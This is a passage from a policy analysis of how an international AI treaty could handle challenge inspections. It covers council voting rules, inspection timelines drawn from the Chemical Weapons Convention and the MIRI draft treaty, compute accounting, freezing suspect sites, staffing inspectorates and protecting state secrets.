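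The ten might well have provided those votes. Under the actual rule, they could let the draft fail without openly opposing Russia, but a blocking rule would have forced them to choose. So the votes under one rule do not reliably show what would happen under another. The case supports the worry that governments will use the right to complain for propaganda. It also shows that the Security Council route would suit an AI treaty badly, because the United States or China would veto an investigation of a well-founded complaint against itself.

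In trade disputes, by contrast, a government that wants a panel to hear its complaint can always get one. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can refuse the request only by consensus, which the complaining government would have to join. The same "reverse consensus" rule applies to rejecting a panel's report. Under the old GATT, the agreement that preceded the WTO, governments could block rulings more easily and many cases dragged on without a result, according to *Settling Disputes*, a chapter of a WTO guide.

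Reverse consensus is the most extreme blocking rule, and the major trading powers accepted it, though for legal panels on trade measures rather than inspections of military laboratories. Appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, and by December 2019 the United States had used this requirement to leave the WTO's appeals body with too few judges to hear cases.

The ILO's Governing Body has more discretion. It can choose whether to appoint a Commission of Inquiry after a complaint, and by FIDH's count most complaints have not led to one. This leaves room for a negotiated settlement, but a complainant with a strong case can't count on an investigation. Unlike most arms control councils, the Governing Body also gives votes to worker and employer representatives, so an accused government needs more than the support of friendly governments to avoid an investigation.

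### Two versions of the MIRI draft

MIRI's ideas appear in two treaty texts with different voting rules. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article III of that text describes a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" to approve a challenge inspection, which would normally mean eight votes.

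Neither article stops the accuser or the accused from voting. If the United States were the suspect, it could vote against the inspection, but eight of the other 14 members could still approve it. An inspection still needs eight votes in favor, so eight members can prevent it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The seats follow the same pattern as the Security Council's. If the members voted as the Security Council did in 2022, the request would fail here too, even without a veto.

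The consensus rule in the other text, by Scher and colleagues, would let the United States or China stop an inspection of itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule and calls it "unanimous consensus".

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspection clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They copied the right to request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but reversed the way the council decides. Under the convention, a suspected government with no vote of its own needs 31 other governments to vote to block an inspection, whereas under their draft the United States or China could block an inspection of itself with its own vote alone.

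Their reasons are that no agreement would work without both powers, and that a council with few members can change the rules quickly as the technology develops. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* explains that early international organisations also required unanimity, because people believed that nobody could impose a decision on an unwilling state. The two powers' own intelligence services might still reveal a suspicious building, but they would not get an inspector inside.

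Consensus would probably work fairly well against countries other than the United States and China. If those two both suspected a hidden cluster in a smaller state, they could approve an inspection the same day. But the treaty would then be stricter with countries that have few chips than with the two leading AI powers, and smaller states would notice this before they signed.

The council may also grow, and every new member would have a veto. Suppose each member independently agrees to nine out of ten justified inspections. A council of two would approve 81% of them, a council of five 59%, and a council of ten 35%. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, and real votes are not independent, but adding members to make the council more representative would also make it less able to act.

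If the chemical convention's rule applied to a council of two, an accusation by one member against the other would bar both from voting. Every such inspection would then go ahead if a vote were needed to block it, and none would if a vote were needed to approve it. A treaty between two rivals may therefore work better without a vote on inspections. Under the American-Soviet INF and START treaties, the parties checked on each other through procedures both had accepted. The MIRI draft could similarly let each power demand inspections of the other without its consent, up to the existing limit of 20 a year.

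Both texts also require the inspected party to approve the inspectors, which gives it a way to stop an inspection apart from the vote. The treaty organisation would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most last-minute objections. But a government that approved hardly anyone would still have something close to a veto, even if a majority had voted for the inspection.

### How strong must a suspicion be?

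Even members who ignored their alliances would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true, *H* the harm of missing a real violation, and *C* the cost of inspecting an innocent party. If the council does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If it inspects, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, assuming that inspectors always find a real violation and so prevent the harm. Inspecting is better when

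*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If missing a violation is 50 times as bad as a needless inspection, the council should inspect whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. In the previous section's imaginary alarm network, one alarm in fifty was genuine, so inspecting on the basis of an alarm alone would be about as good as not inspecting. After clarification requests had reduced the suspects to fourteen, four of them guilty, *p* would be 29% and the case for inspecting would be overwhelming.

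Inspectors will miss some violations, especially when an operator can delete the evidence. If they would detect only half of real violations, an inspection prevents only half of *H*, and the threshold rises to about 4%. If they would detect one in ten, the threshold is 17%. Delay gives the operator time to delete evidence, so it makes an inspection less likely to succeed and weakens the case for holding one. Four days of debate under the test ban treaty's rule may do little harm to a search for radioactive debris, but could seriously harm an inspection that depends on a server log.

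Governments can use this formula and still disagree about whether to inspect, because they disagree about *H*. A government that fears human extinction from superintelligence might set *H* at a thousand times *C* and want an inspection when the probability of a violation is only 0.1%. Another might see a forbidden training run mainly as unfair competition, set *H* at twice *C*, and want an inspection only when the probability reaches 33%. If they agreed on the facts and both put the probability at 10%, the first would vote for an inspection and the second would vote against it. An inspection puts the inspected state's secrets at risk, while every state shares the harm of a missed violation, so a government will tend to think *C* is small when another state is being inspected.

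The default rule determines which member's vote is decisive. Suppose 39 members of a 41-seat council can vote, all of them vote honestly, and the levels of suspicion above which they would support an inspection run evenly from 1% to 39%. If an inspection needs 28 votes in favor, suspicion must exceed 28%. If it goes ahead unless 31 members oppose it, nine supporters are enough, so suspicion only has to exceed 9%. By choosing the default, negotiators therefore choose how cautious the decisive member will be, and they have to do so before they know who will be accused.

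### The case for each rule

Supporters of an approval rule can argue as follows:

1. Inspections harm innocent parties by exposing secrets, interrupting work and casting suspicion on them.
2. Some governments will make accusations that they do not believe.
3. An accuser bears little of the cost and so has too little reason to hold back.
4. Other governments can judge whether the evidence is good enough.

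It follows that an accuser should have to persuade them first.

Russia's complaint in 2022 makes it plausible that some parties would make insincere accusations. The harm to innocent parties is less certain, because an inspection can also clear them. Asada expects inspections that find no breach to increase confidence among the parties, and an innocent government might prefer a week-long inspection to years of rumours.

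A treaty can also penalize bad accusations without giving the council a say over every honest one. Under the test ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations. The council can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. The chemical convention mentions only making the state pay a share of the costs, although its blocking rule leaves it more exposed to abuse. An AI treaty with a blocking rule should adopt the test ban treaty's stronger penalties.

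The premise about judging evidence is the weakest one for AI. The test ban treaty provides for a worldwide network of seismic, radionuclide and other sensors, with equal access to the data for every party, so council members could form their own view of a suspected explosion. No comparable network exists for AI training. Most members would see only what the accuser's intelligence services were willing to release, and their votes would depend largely on how far they trusted the accuser.

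The argument for a blocking rule rests on three assumptions. The first is that missing a violation is much worse than conducting a needless inspection. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of superintelligence will agree, but others may not. The second is that evidence disappears while an accuser collects votes, which is a good assumption for AI. The third is that governments often abstain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. FDD's figures suggest that they do, although the figures can't show why any government abstained.

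Deterrence strengthens the argument. Asada sees the main value of challenge inspections in discouraging violations, which works only if an inspection could happen. A government that can count on 20 friendly or timid members of a 51-seat council has little reason to fear an inspection that the council must first approve. Under the chemical convention, it would need 31 governments to vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours, and it could hardly be sure of those votes when it started cheating.

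The blocking rule also depends on a large majority recognising abuse and stopping it, which is doubtful. Twelve hours is a short time for 31 foreign ministries to read a request and send instructions, and a government that wanted to harass a rival could prepare a request that looked proper. The blocking vote probably protects only against absurd requests. Penalties, an annual limit and restrictions on what inspectors may see would have to deal with the rest.

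It may be best for an AI treaty to set different defaults for different degrees of intrusion, as the test ban treaty does for drilling. The error-cost formula supports this. Suppose again that missing a violation does a harm of 50, and that counting the chips in a suspicious building does a harm of 1 to an innocent owner. The count is then worthwhile if the probability of a violation is at least about 2%. If reading the owner's training code would do a harm of 20, the probability must be at least about 29%. A blocking rule would suit the count, and inspectors could then ask the council to approve access to the code. By then they would have evidence of their own, so the council would no longer depend on the accuser's word.

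### Would the great powers accept a blocking rule?

A government with many secrets and many rivals has good reason to fear a rule under which almost any request for an investigation succeeds. If the United States or China refused to join because of that rule, the treaty would lose one of the two states that matter most. An approval rule might then be necessary to have a treaty at all.

The precedents are mixed. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to block it. But no country has ever used a challenge inspection, so none of the three has had to accept one. The test ban treaty requires a vote to approve an inspection, which suggests that governments were less willing to accept automatic inspections where nuclear weapons were concerned. If they come to see advanced AI as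 equally important to their security, their negotiators will probably ask for something closer to the test ban treaty's rule.

Forethought's overview mentions "concurrent majorities", a compromise in which a proposal must win a majority in each of several blocs. This rule would protect suspects more if an AI treaty used it for approving inspections, because the American and Chinese blocs would each have a veto. If the treaty used it for stopping inspections instead, a suspect would need votes from the rival bloc as well as its own. Neither bloc could then protect its members alone, but governments could still reject a request that both blocs considered absurd.

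A great power's membership is also worth less if the power can never be investigated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty with a blocking rule drives both powers away and covers only 20% of the world's chips, but every serious suspicion about those chips is investigated. A treaty with an approval rule includes both powers and covers 90% of the chips, but only half of the serious suspicions are investigated. If those investigations are spread evenly, they reach 45% of the world's chips, more than under the blocking rule. But if the two powers hold 80 of the 90 percentage points and always veto inspections of themselves, investigations can reach at most 10%. Their membership would still be worth having for the routine monitoring, but the other parties would have to rely on that monitoring alone for four-fifths of the world's chips.

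## What investigators may do at a suspected site

An inspection's value depends on how soon inspectors get inside and what they may examine. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both in 61 paragraphs of its Verification Annex. These paragraphs show what states were willing to sign, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work.

### A chemical inspection, hour by hour

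Before filing a request, the accuser may ask the Director-General whether the technical secretariat could act on it immediately. The inspected state (the host) learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. If the host has never declared the site, these deadlines then apply:

| Latest time after landing | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | The host has started recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
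| 24 hours | Both sides have agreed on a perimeter, or the host has proposed a wider one |
| 36 hours | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours | The inspectors have access to the site |
| 192 hours | The inspectors leave, if they entered at the last moment and stayed the full 84 hours |

A host that rejects the requested perimeter can propose a larger one around it. If the dispute continues, the inspectors wait at the larger perimeter for up to 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter applies. The host can therefore delay them by up to three days, but it must still let them into the area the accuser named. While they wait, the inspectors may take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band 50 metres wide around the site. These samples could reveal a nerve agent, but inspectors outside a data centre would mostly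 detect heat and noise.

Declared chemical plants have to admit inspectors much sooner, within 27 hours. The host has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, and the briefing before entry may last no more than three. A state therefore gets four times as long to open a site it never declared. This may be because such a site could be a military base that has nothing to do with chemicals. An AI treaty should require undeclared sites to open sooner than declared ones, because a hidden data centre would lack the cameras and regular visits that a declared one would already have.

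*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a law journal article, suggests that watching the exits may be the most important advantage of a challenge inspection, because it makes it hard to move weapons out before the team arrives. But the inspectors may not search people leaving on foot or their private cars. This gap matters little when the evidence is a truckload of munitions, but a large AI model, which consists of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, fits on a portable drive. Someone could also send the model over a network, so an AI treaty would have to count network connections as exits.

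The 84-hour limit applies unless the host agrees to extend it. That should be enough time to count chips but probably not to check a year of computing records. The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. They must also assess how much access and cooperation they received, so that other governments can tell a clean site from one the inspectors hardly saw.

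### The MIRI draft's terms

Scher and colleagues address the same subject in six short clauses. Under these clauses, the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days after receiving notice (12 hours before they arrive in the country and 108 hours after).

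The shorter deadline leaves the host less time to remove evidence, but also less time to protect secrets unrelated to AI, which may make the host more likely to refuse the inspection. Inspectors also need time to travel. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach declared clusters within 12 hours from an international airport, but an undeclared cluster could be anywhere. Meeting the deadline would require a team permanently on call. The chemical convention's parties asked for this kind of readiness in 2003, and the Director-General was still reporting on it in July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

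During the 24 hours, "officials from a Party" may inspect any people or vehicles leaving the site. This covers people on foot, whom the chemical convention leaves out, but the draft doesn't mention network connections or specify which party the officials come from. If they come from the accuser, American agents could be searching Chinese engineers outside a Chinese laboratory, which Beijing is unlikely to allow. If they come from the host, which is also a party, the suspect would be checking itself. Giving the job to the technical secretariat would be better.

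Letting the host approve the inspectors makes it more likely to admit them, because it has less reason to fear spies. But the draft sets no deadline for approval, so the host could accept an inspection and then spend a week objecting to individual inspectors. The accuser must also approve the team, and could reject it to keep the suspicion from being resolved.

Under the chemical convention, the Director-General chooses the team from a list of specially designated inspectors and excludes nationals of the accusing and host countries. The accuser may send an observer. The host can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. An AI treaty could keep advance approval without the delay by requiring each party to accept a minimum number of inspectors when it joins, then letting the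 Director-General choose among them.

The limit of 20 inspections a year in any one party's territory has no equivalent in the chemical convention, but governments disagreed over a similar limit in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept in return for less exposure to spying. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The limit of 20 is a similar judgement, and not counting return visits to the same site would make it less restrictive.

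The draft does not specify how long inspectors may stay, which records they may see or when they must report. Experience in Syria suggests that leaving these terms open is risky. Trapp explains that the OPCW's fact-finding mission there had no terms of reference negotiated among the parties. It depended on what the Syrian and later the Russian governments would support, which exposed it to accusations of bias.

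### What could settle an AI allegation

OPCW inspectors examine buildings and equipment, read records, take photographs, interview staff and collect samples. AI inspectors could do all of this except collect samples. What they should look for depends on the alleged violation.

Counting chips is the easiest part of an inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A count could prove within a day or so that a building holds an undeclared cluster.

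Investigators can also use a chip count to calculate the most computing that could have taken place. If 1,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough for two runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the operator can show that just over half of those operations went on permitted work, too few remain for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Over a full year the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the operator would have to account for 92% of them. An innocent company with patchy records might therefore be unable to disprove an old suspicion, which is a reason to investigate early and to make operators keep good records.

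Scher and Thiergart doubt that power records alone could reveal what a well-resourced state was computing, though temporary access to the code would help. Network records could provide more evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world and fingerprinting the data that crosses it. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file that doesn't reveal the file's contents. An inspector can use it later to check whether a file the operator produces is the one that crossed the link. Somebody would have to install the equipment in advance, so it would help at declared data centres but not at a hidden warehouse.

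Logs record what the operator says the chips did. To test them, inspectors can re-run part of the declared work:

1. The operator supplies the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.
2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. They repeat the computation from one saved copy to the next on machines they trust.
4. They compare the result with what the operator declared.

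If a share *f* of the declared work is false and inspectors re-run *n* pieces, the chance that they pick at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. To hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in the 60-day example, the operator would have to misdescribe 48% of the work, and inspectors who re-ran five pieces would have a 96% chance of picking a false one. In the year-long example, the false share could be as low as 8%, and inspectors would need to re-run about 40 pieces to have the same chance.

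These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a re-run always exposes a false piece. According to Baker and colleagues, recognising code and data designed to fool such a check is an open research problem.

Finding trusted computers for the analysis is also a problem. The OPCW sends chemical samples to a network of accredited laboratories, which must regularly pass its tests. The equivalent for AI would be a data centre that both sides trust with secret code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The MIRI draft also forbids inspectors at monitored training runs from taking data or storage devices out of the building. If the same rule applied to challenge inspections, inspectors would have to bring the trusted computers to the suspected site.

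Interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that they only work if the people involved can't lie convincingly. Interviews would matter most for banned research. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and each researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official from the home state might protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but would also discourage them from admitting anything their government wanted to hide.

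Researchers agree more about visiting sites than about how to check the computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only four include interviews or other human intelligence, and three include re-running declared work. The eight proposals aren't fully independent, because two share an author, Scher.

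Most of the technical methods are also unfinished. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still call for more research and testing. Inspectors today could probably confirm that a cluster was undeclared, but would have much more trouble proving that a declared cluster had exceeded the training limit.

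### How far a run could get before inspectors arrive

A training run can continue while governments exchange questions and answers. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each again sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total and reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 2.9 days. The MIRI draft allows five days for clarification and one for access. Even if the Council votes instantly, the cluster can perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations in those six days, about twice the limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach the limit, so it would have performed about a fifth of that many operations when inspectors arrived.

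The table shows how much of the limit each cluster could use up under different procedures. It leaves out voting time and, for the chemical convention, any time between the request and the notice to the host.

| Procedure | Days until access | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, inspection only | 1 | 35% | 3% |
| MIRI draft, clarification first | 6 | 207% | 21% |
| Chemical convention, inspection only | 5 | 173% | 17% |
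| Chemical convention, clarification first | 15 | 518% | 52% |

Faster chips would leave investigators less time. At the 10^15 operations a second that Scher and colleagues use for an H100, the larger cluster would cross the limit in 28 hours and the smaller one in 12 days. The run may also have started weeks before anyone became suspicious.

Late inspections can still be worthwhile, because crossing the draft's limit does not produce a superintelligence. The larger cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, so inspectors who stopped it on day six would prevent about four-fifths of those operations.

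The larger cluster is also easier to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Other governments might notice a 10,000-chip site during construction and could ask about it before training began. A 1,000-chip site might escape notice for years, but if someone found it early in a run, there would be time to ask about it and visit.

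Skipping clarification saves the most time. The MIRI draft seems to allow this, since its article on inspections lets a party request one without any earlier step. But under the article on disputes, a party may request an inspection if a concern "is not resolved", so a suspected party could argue that the five days must pass first. An AI treaty should expressly rule out that argument, as the chemical convention does. Skipping clarification would still save little time if the Council took a week to agree.

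### Freezing the site

Interim measures could limit the damage while the parties argue, but the Chemical Weapons Convention provides few of them. Inspectors may watch the exits, but their procedures may not unreasonably hamper or delay the facility's normal operation. This restriction makes sense for a factory that might be complying, but a suspected data centre might be violating the treaty through its normal operation.

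Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a monitored training run that shows worrying capabilities, and a government that discovers an illegal run must halt it. Neither provision clearly covers a run at a hidden site whose existence the government denies. The Council can impose extra restrictions after it finds a violation, but that would be too late to halt such a run.

A treaty could add a temporary freeze, starting with its least disruptive parts:

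- As soon as a complaint arrives, the operator must keep all logs, code and saved models.
- No chips or storage devices may leave the site. The draft already requires the technical body's approval before anyone moves chips between declared sites.
- The operator saves any large training run and pauses it until inspectors have looked at it.
- If nobody can establish what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and inspectors check that they stay off.

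Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on switching chips off when other checks fail, and they expect this to work even if monitoring doesn't. But they assess only whether it is technically possible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

An innocent operator would lose money during a pause but could resume training from the saved copy. At the draft's 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. Assuming for illustration that they last four years, a week of idleness wastes about $1.5 million of their value. A treaty fund could repay that, though it would be harder to compensate the operator for lost customers.

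A government hiding a cluster might ignore the freeze, but investigators would then only have to prove that the site was still running, not what its chips were computing. Heat or power use might reveal from outside that the site was running, at least if it was large.

The freeze would need to start without a vote, since a suspect state with a veto would block it. But then a state could use complaints to shut down a rival's data centres. As a compromise, the duty to keep records could apply automatically, and the Director-General could order a pause of a few days, which would lapse unless the inspectors had found something suspicious.

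### Who the inspectors would be

Governments have often inspected each other directly. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used this example in their analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties supplied the inspectors 95% of the time, and an international institution did so 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, an international institution supplied them 47.4% of the time.

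They see this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectorate. Two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred could hardly coordinate such visits, and a neutral team's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures are weaker support than they may appear, because more than half of the multilateral cases did not use institutional inspectors, and 4.9% of a set of 99 is at most four mechanisms.

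The analysis comes from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and shows only associations. For example, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. That may be because institutions have the staff to run such equipment, or because they inspect things that are easier to monitor remotely, such as nuclear material in storage. Either way, they have more experience with the continuous monitoring that data centres would need.

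The analysis also found that all ten promises not to interfere with other states' satellites and similar means of monitoring were in bilateral treaties. However, Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral, so the count may be incomplete. They include such a promise in their draft, which relies heavily on national intelligence.

The draft mixes the two models. Besides the technical body's staff, it uses American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs and American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. This probably suits the United States and China, which would trust their own experts more than an international official. Other parties would have to accept inspectors from two governments whose companies compete with their own.

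Good inspectors would be hard to find under either model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Technicians can count chips and check seals, but the treaty organisation would need a few such engineers to read training code and recognise false explanations.

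An AI inspectorate would also have to keep its inspectors. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. The OPCW has relaxed the rule slightly by allowing former staff to be rehired once for another seven years, in no more than 20 posts at a time (OPCW 2025). An AI inspectorate could avoid a fixed limit, although inspectors who stayed too long might fall behind a field that changes every few months.

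Borrowing engineers from governments or AI companies for a year or two would fill posts faster, but it would risk their independence. Trapp considers it essential that the technical secretariat's staff take no instructions from any government. An engineer who expected to return to a government or company job might follow that rule and still hesitate to report something that would embarrass a future employer.

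## Protecting state secrets during an investigation

An inspector who understands training code well enough to spot a false explanation can also remember the rest of what they read. If the site belongs to an army or an intelligence agency, even an innocent host will want to limit what inspectors see. The accusing government will want to hide how it knew where to send them, because its complaint probably relies on satellites, intercepted messages or a person inside the project. Both governments' secrecy makes it harder to establish what happened, but the two problems require different remedies.

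### Managed access at a chemical site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host and the inspectors negotiate how far the team may go into any particular building and what it may do there. Before entry, the host can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the complaint. It may protect them in several ways:

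- It can remove sensitive papers from offices.
- It can cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers.
- It can log off computers and turn off devices that show data.
- It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.
- It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all.
- In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

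The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take measures needed to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the complaint. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

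The limit on sample analysis protects secrets because a full analysis of waste water could reveal what fuel or explosive a plant makes. An instrument that reports only whether traces of a nerve agent are present doesn't reveal this, but still lets inspectors check for what the treaty bans.

### When the computer is the evidence

Logging off the computers at a suspected nerve agent plant hides recipes and production schedules, but inspectors can still examine the reactors, the pipes and the residue inside them. At a data centre, the code, logs and saved models that would prove a banned training run are on the computers. If the host logs them off, inspectors can still count the servers and feel their heat, but they can't tell a banned run from permitted work such as weather forecasting. An AI treaty that copied the chemical weapons treaty's list of protective measures would give a violator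 a lawful way to withhold the decisive evidence.

If the complaint is about an undeclared cluster, the host can protect its secrets without hindering the investigation much. Inspectors could still count the chips even if the host covered every screen in the building. Investigating a site that is allowed to have the chips is harder.

Suppose an air force has a declared data centre with 2,000 chips. Most of its work is lawful and secret, such as using existing AI models to analyse satellite pictures. A rival alleges that over the past 60 days, some of the chips trained a forbidden model. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the previous section's examples, the centre could have performed 4.1 × 10^24 operations in that time, about four times the MIRI draft's limit for a single run.

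The air force offers to open some of its records and keep the rest closed. The closed records can't hide a run above the limit if they account for less than 24% of the computing, because 24% of 4.1 × 10^24 is about 10^24. In general, the share *s* that a host can keep secret must satisfy

*s* < *L* / (*N* × *r* × *t*),

where *L* is the training limit, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the operations each performs per second and *t* is the period in seconds.

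| Chips | Period under suspicion | Largest share of the computing the host can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 days | 48% |
| 2,000 | 60 days | 24% |
| 10,000 | 60 days | 5% |
| 2,000 | One year | 4% |

These shares rule out only a run above 10^24 operations. To show that it had no unreported run above the draft's lower threshold of 10^22, the air force would have to open all but 0.24% of its records. If secret work takes up most of its machines, the air force can't meet either standard, and its offer would look the same whether it was innocent or guilty.

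Choosing records at random would not solve this. If a quarter of the computing went on the banned run and inspectors re-ran five pieces of work chosen at random, they would have a 76% chance of picking at least one from that run. But on average, nearly four of the five would be lawful military secrets, and at an innocent site all five would be. Random selection works better for buildings at a chemical site, because inspectors can learn something useful from a building even after the host has covered the sensitive equipment.

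### Proving compliance without opening the records

Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. Managed access fits best under oversight, since it depends on people visiting a site and judging what they see. At the air force's data centre, proofs and built-in equipment would have to replace much of this inspection.

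The proofs would come from cryptography. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods that let one side run agreed code on its private data and show only the result. The other side can confirm that the right code ran on the right data. For a training limit, the procedure might go like this:

1. While the chips are working, the operator records what they do and gives the treaty organisation a fingerprint of each record.
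2. After a complaint, both sides agree on a program that adds up the operations in each training run.
3. The operator runs the program on its secret records and produces a mathematical proof of the result.
4. Inspectors check the proof against the fingerprints and learn only whether any recorded run exceeded the limit.

This would be the AI equivalent of a chemical test that shows only whether a nerve agent is present. The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing, says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its data. Dong was discussing safety checks on AI models rather than treaty inspections.

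However, a proof covers only the records that the operator supplies. The air force could produce valid proofs about its lawful work and leave out the banned run. Chemical inspectors avoid this problem by taking their own samples from the pipes. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared computing from showing that no undeclared computing took place. Cryptography helps mainly with declared computing. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors also need an independent measure of how much computing the chips did in total.

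Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and the accuser could learn a lot by asking a series of questions. If each question halves the range of possible sizes for a secret run, ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The treaty should therefore fix the question in advance, so the accuser can ask whether a run broke the limit but not how large it was.

### Equipment that both sides could trust

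Measuring the total requires equipment at the site. Baker and colleagues consider devices that intercept the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and security features inside the chips. The host may fear that a device contains a hidden transmitter, while the accuser may fear that the host has tampered with it. They propose having both sides vet the devices and analysing the data on small computing clusters that both can physically secure.

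Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed view, but the parties may not trust the supplier. The Chinese air force would probably not rely on features designed by an American company, nor would the Pentagon rely on Chinese ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust by controlling where information can move. If a chip can send out nothing except an agreed answer, it can't leak anything else, even if someone has tampered with it. The other side would still need to confirm the answer, perhaps by repeating the calculation on its own machine inside the same sealed room.

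Arms control inspectors have sometimes used a much simpler measurement. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. AI offers no comparable signal, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), because a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict. But under a treaty that limits training, inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, not predict what a model will do, and there may be a physical difference they can check.

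With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Scher and colleagues explain that chips joined by slow cables can therefore run models but effectively can't train them. If the air force accepted slow cables in its secret data halls, inspectors could check the cables without uncovering the screens.

This is probably the most practical way to protect secret work that only uses existing models. It has to be in place before a suspicion arises, because inspectors who find slow cables today can't tell what was there last month. Slow cables would also prevent the air force from training lawful models in those halls. If someone discovered how to train well over slow connections, the cables would no longer be evidence that no training was taking place.

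*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, concludes that with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about the long run. For now, though, inspectors at the air force's data centre would probably have to either read its secrets or leave without an answer.

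### Lighter monitoring for sensitive sites

Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body treat data centres differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and tighter security during those visits. Scher and colleagues expect that some armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want any monitoring, and hope this flexibility will make the agreement easier to accept. They acknowledge that it could damage the agreement if other parties think it unfair.

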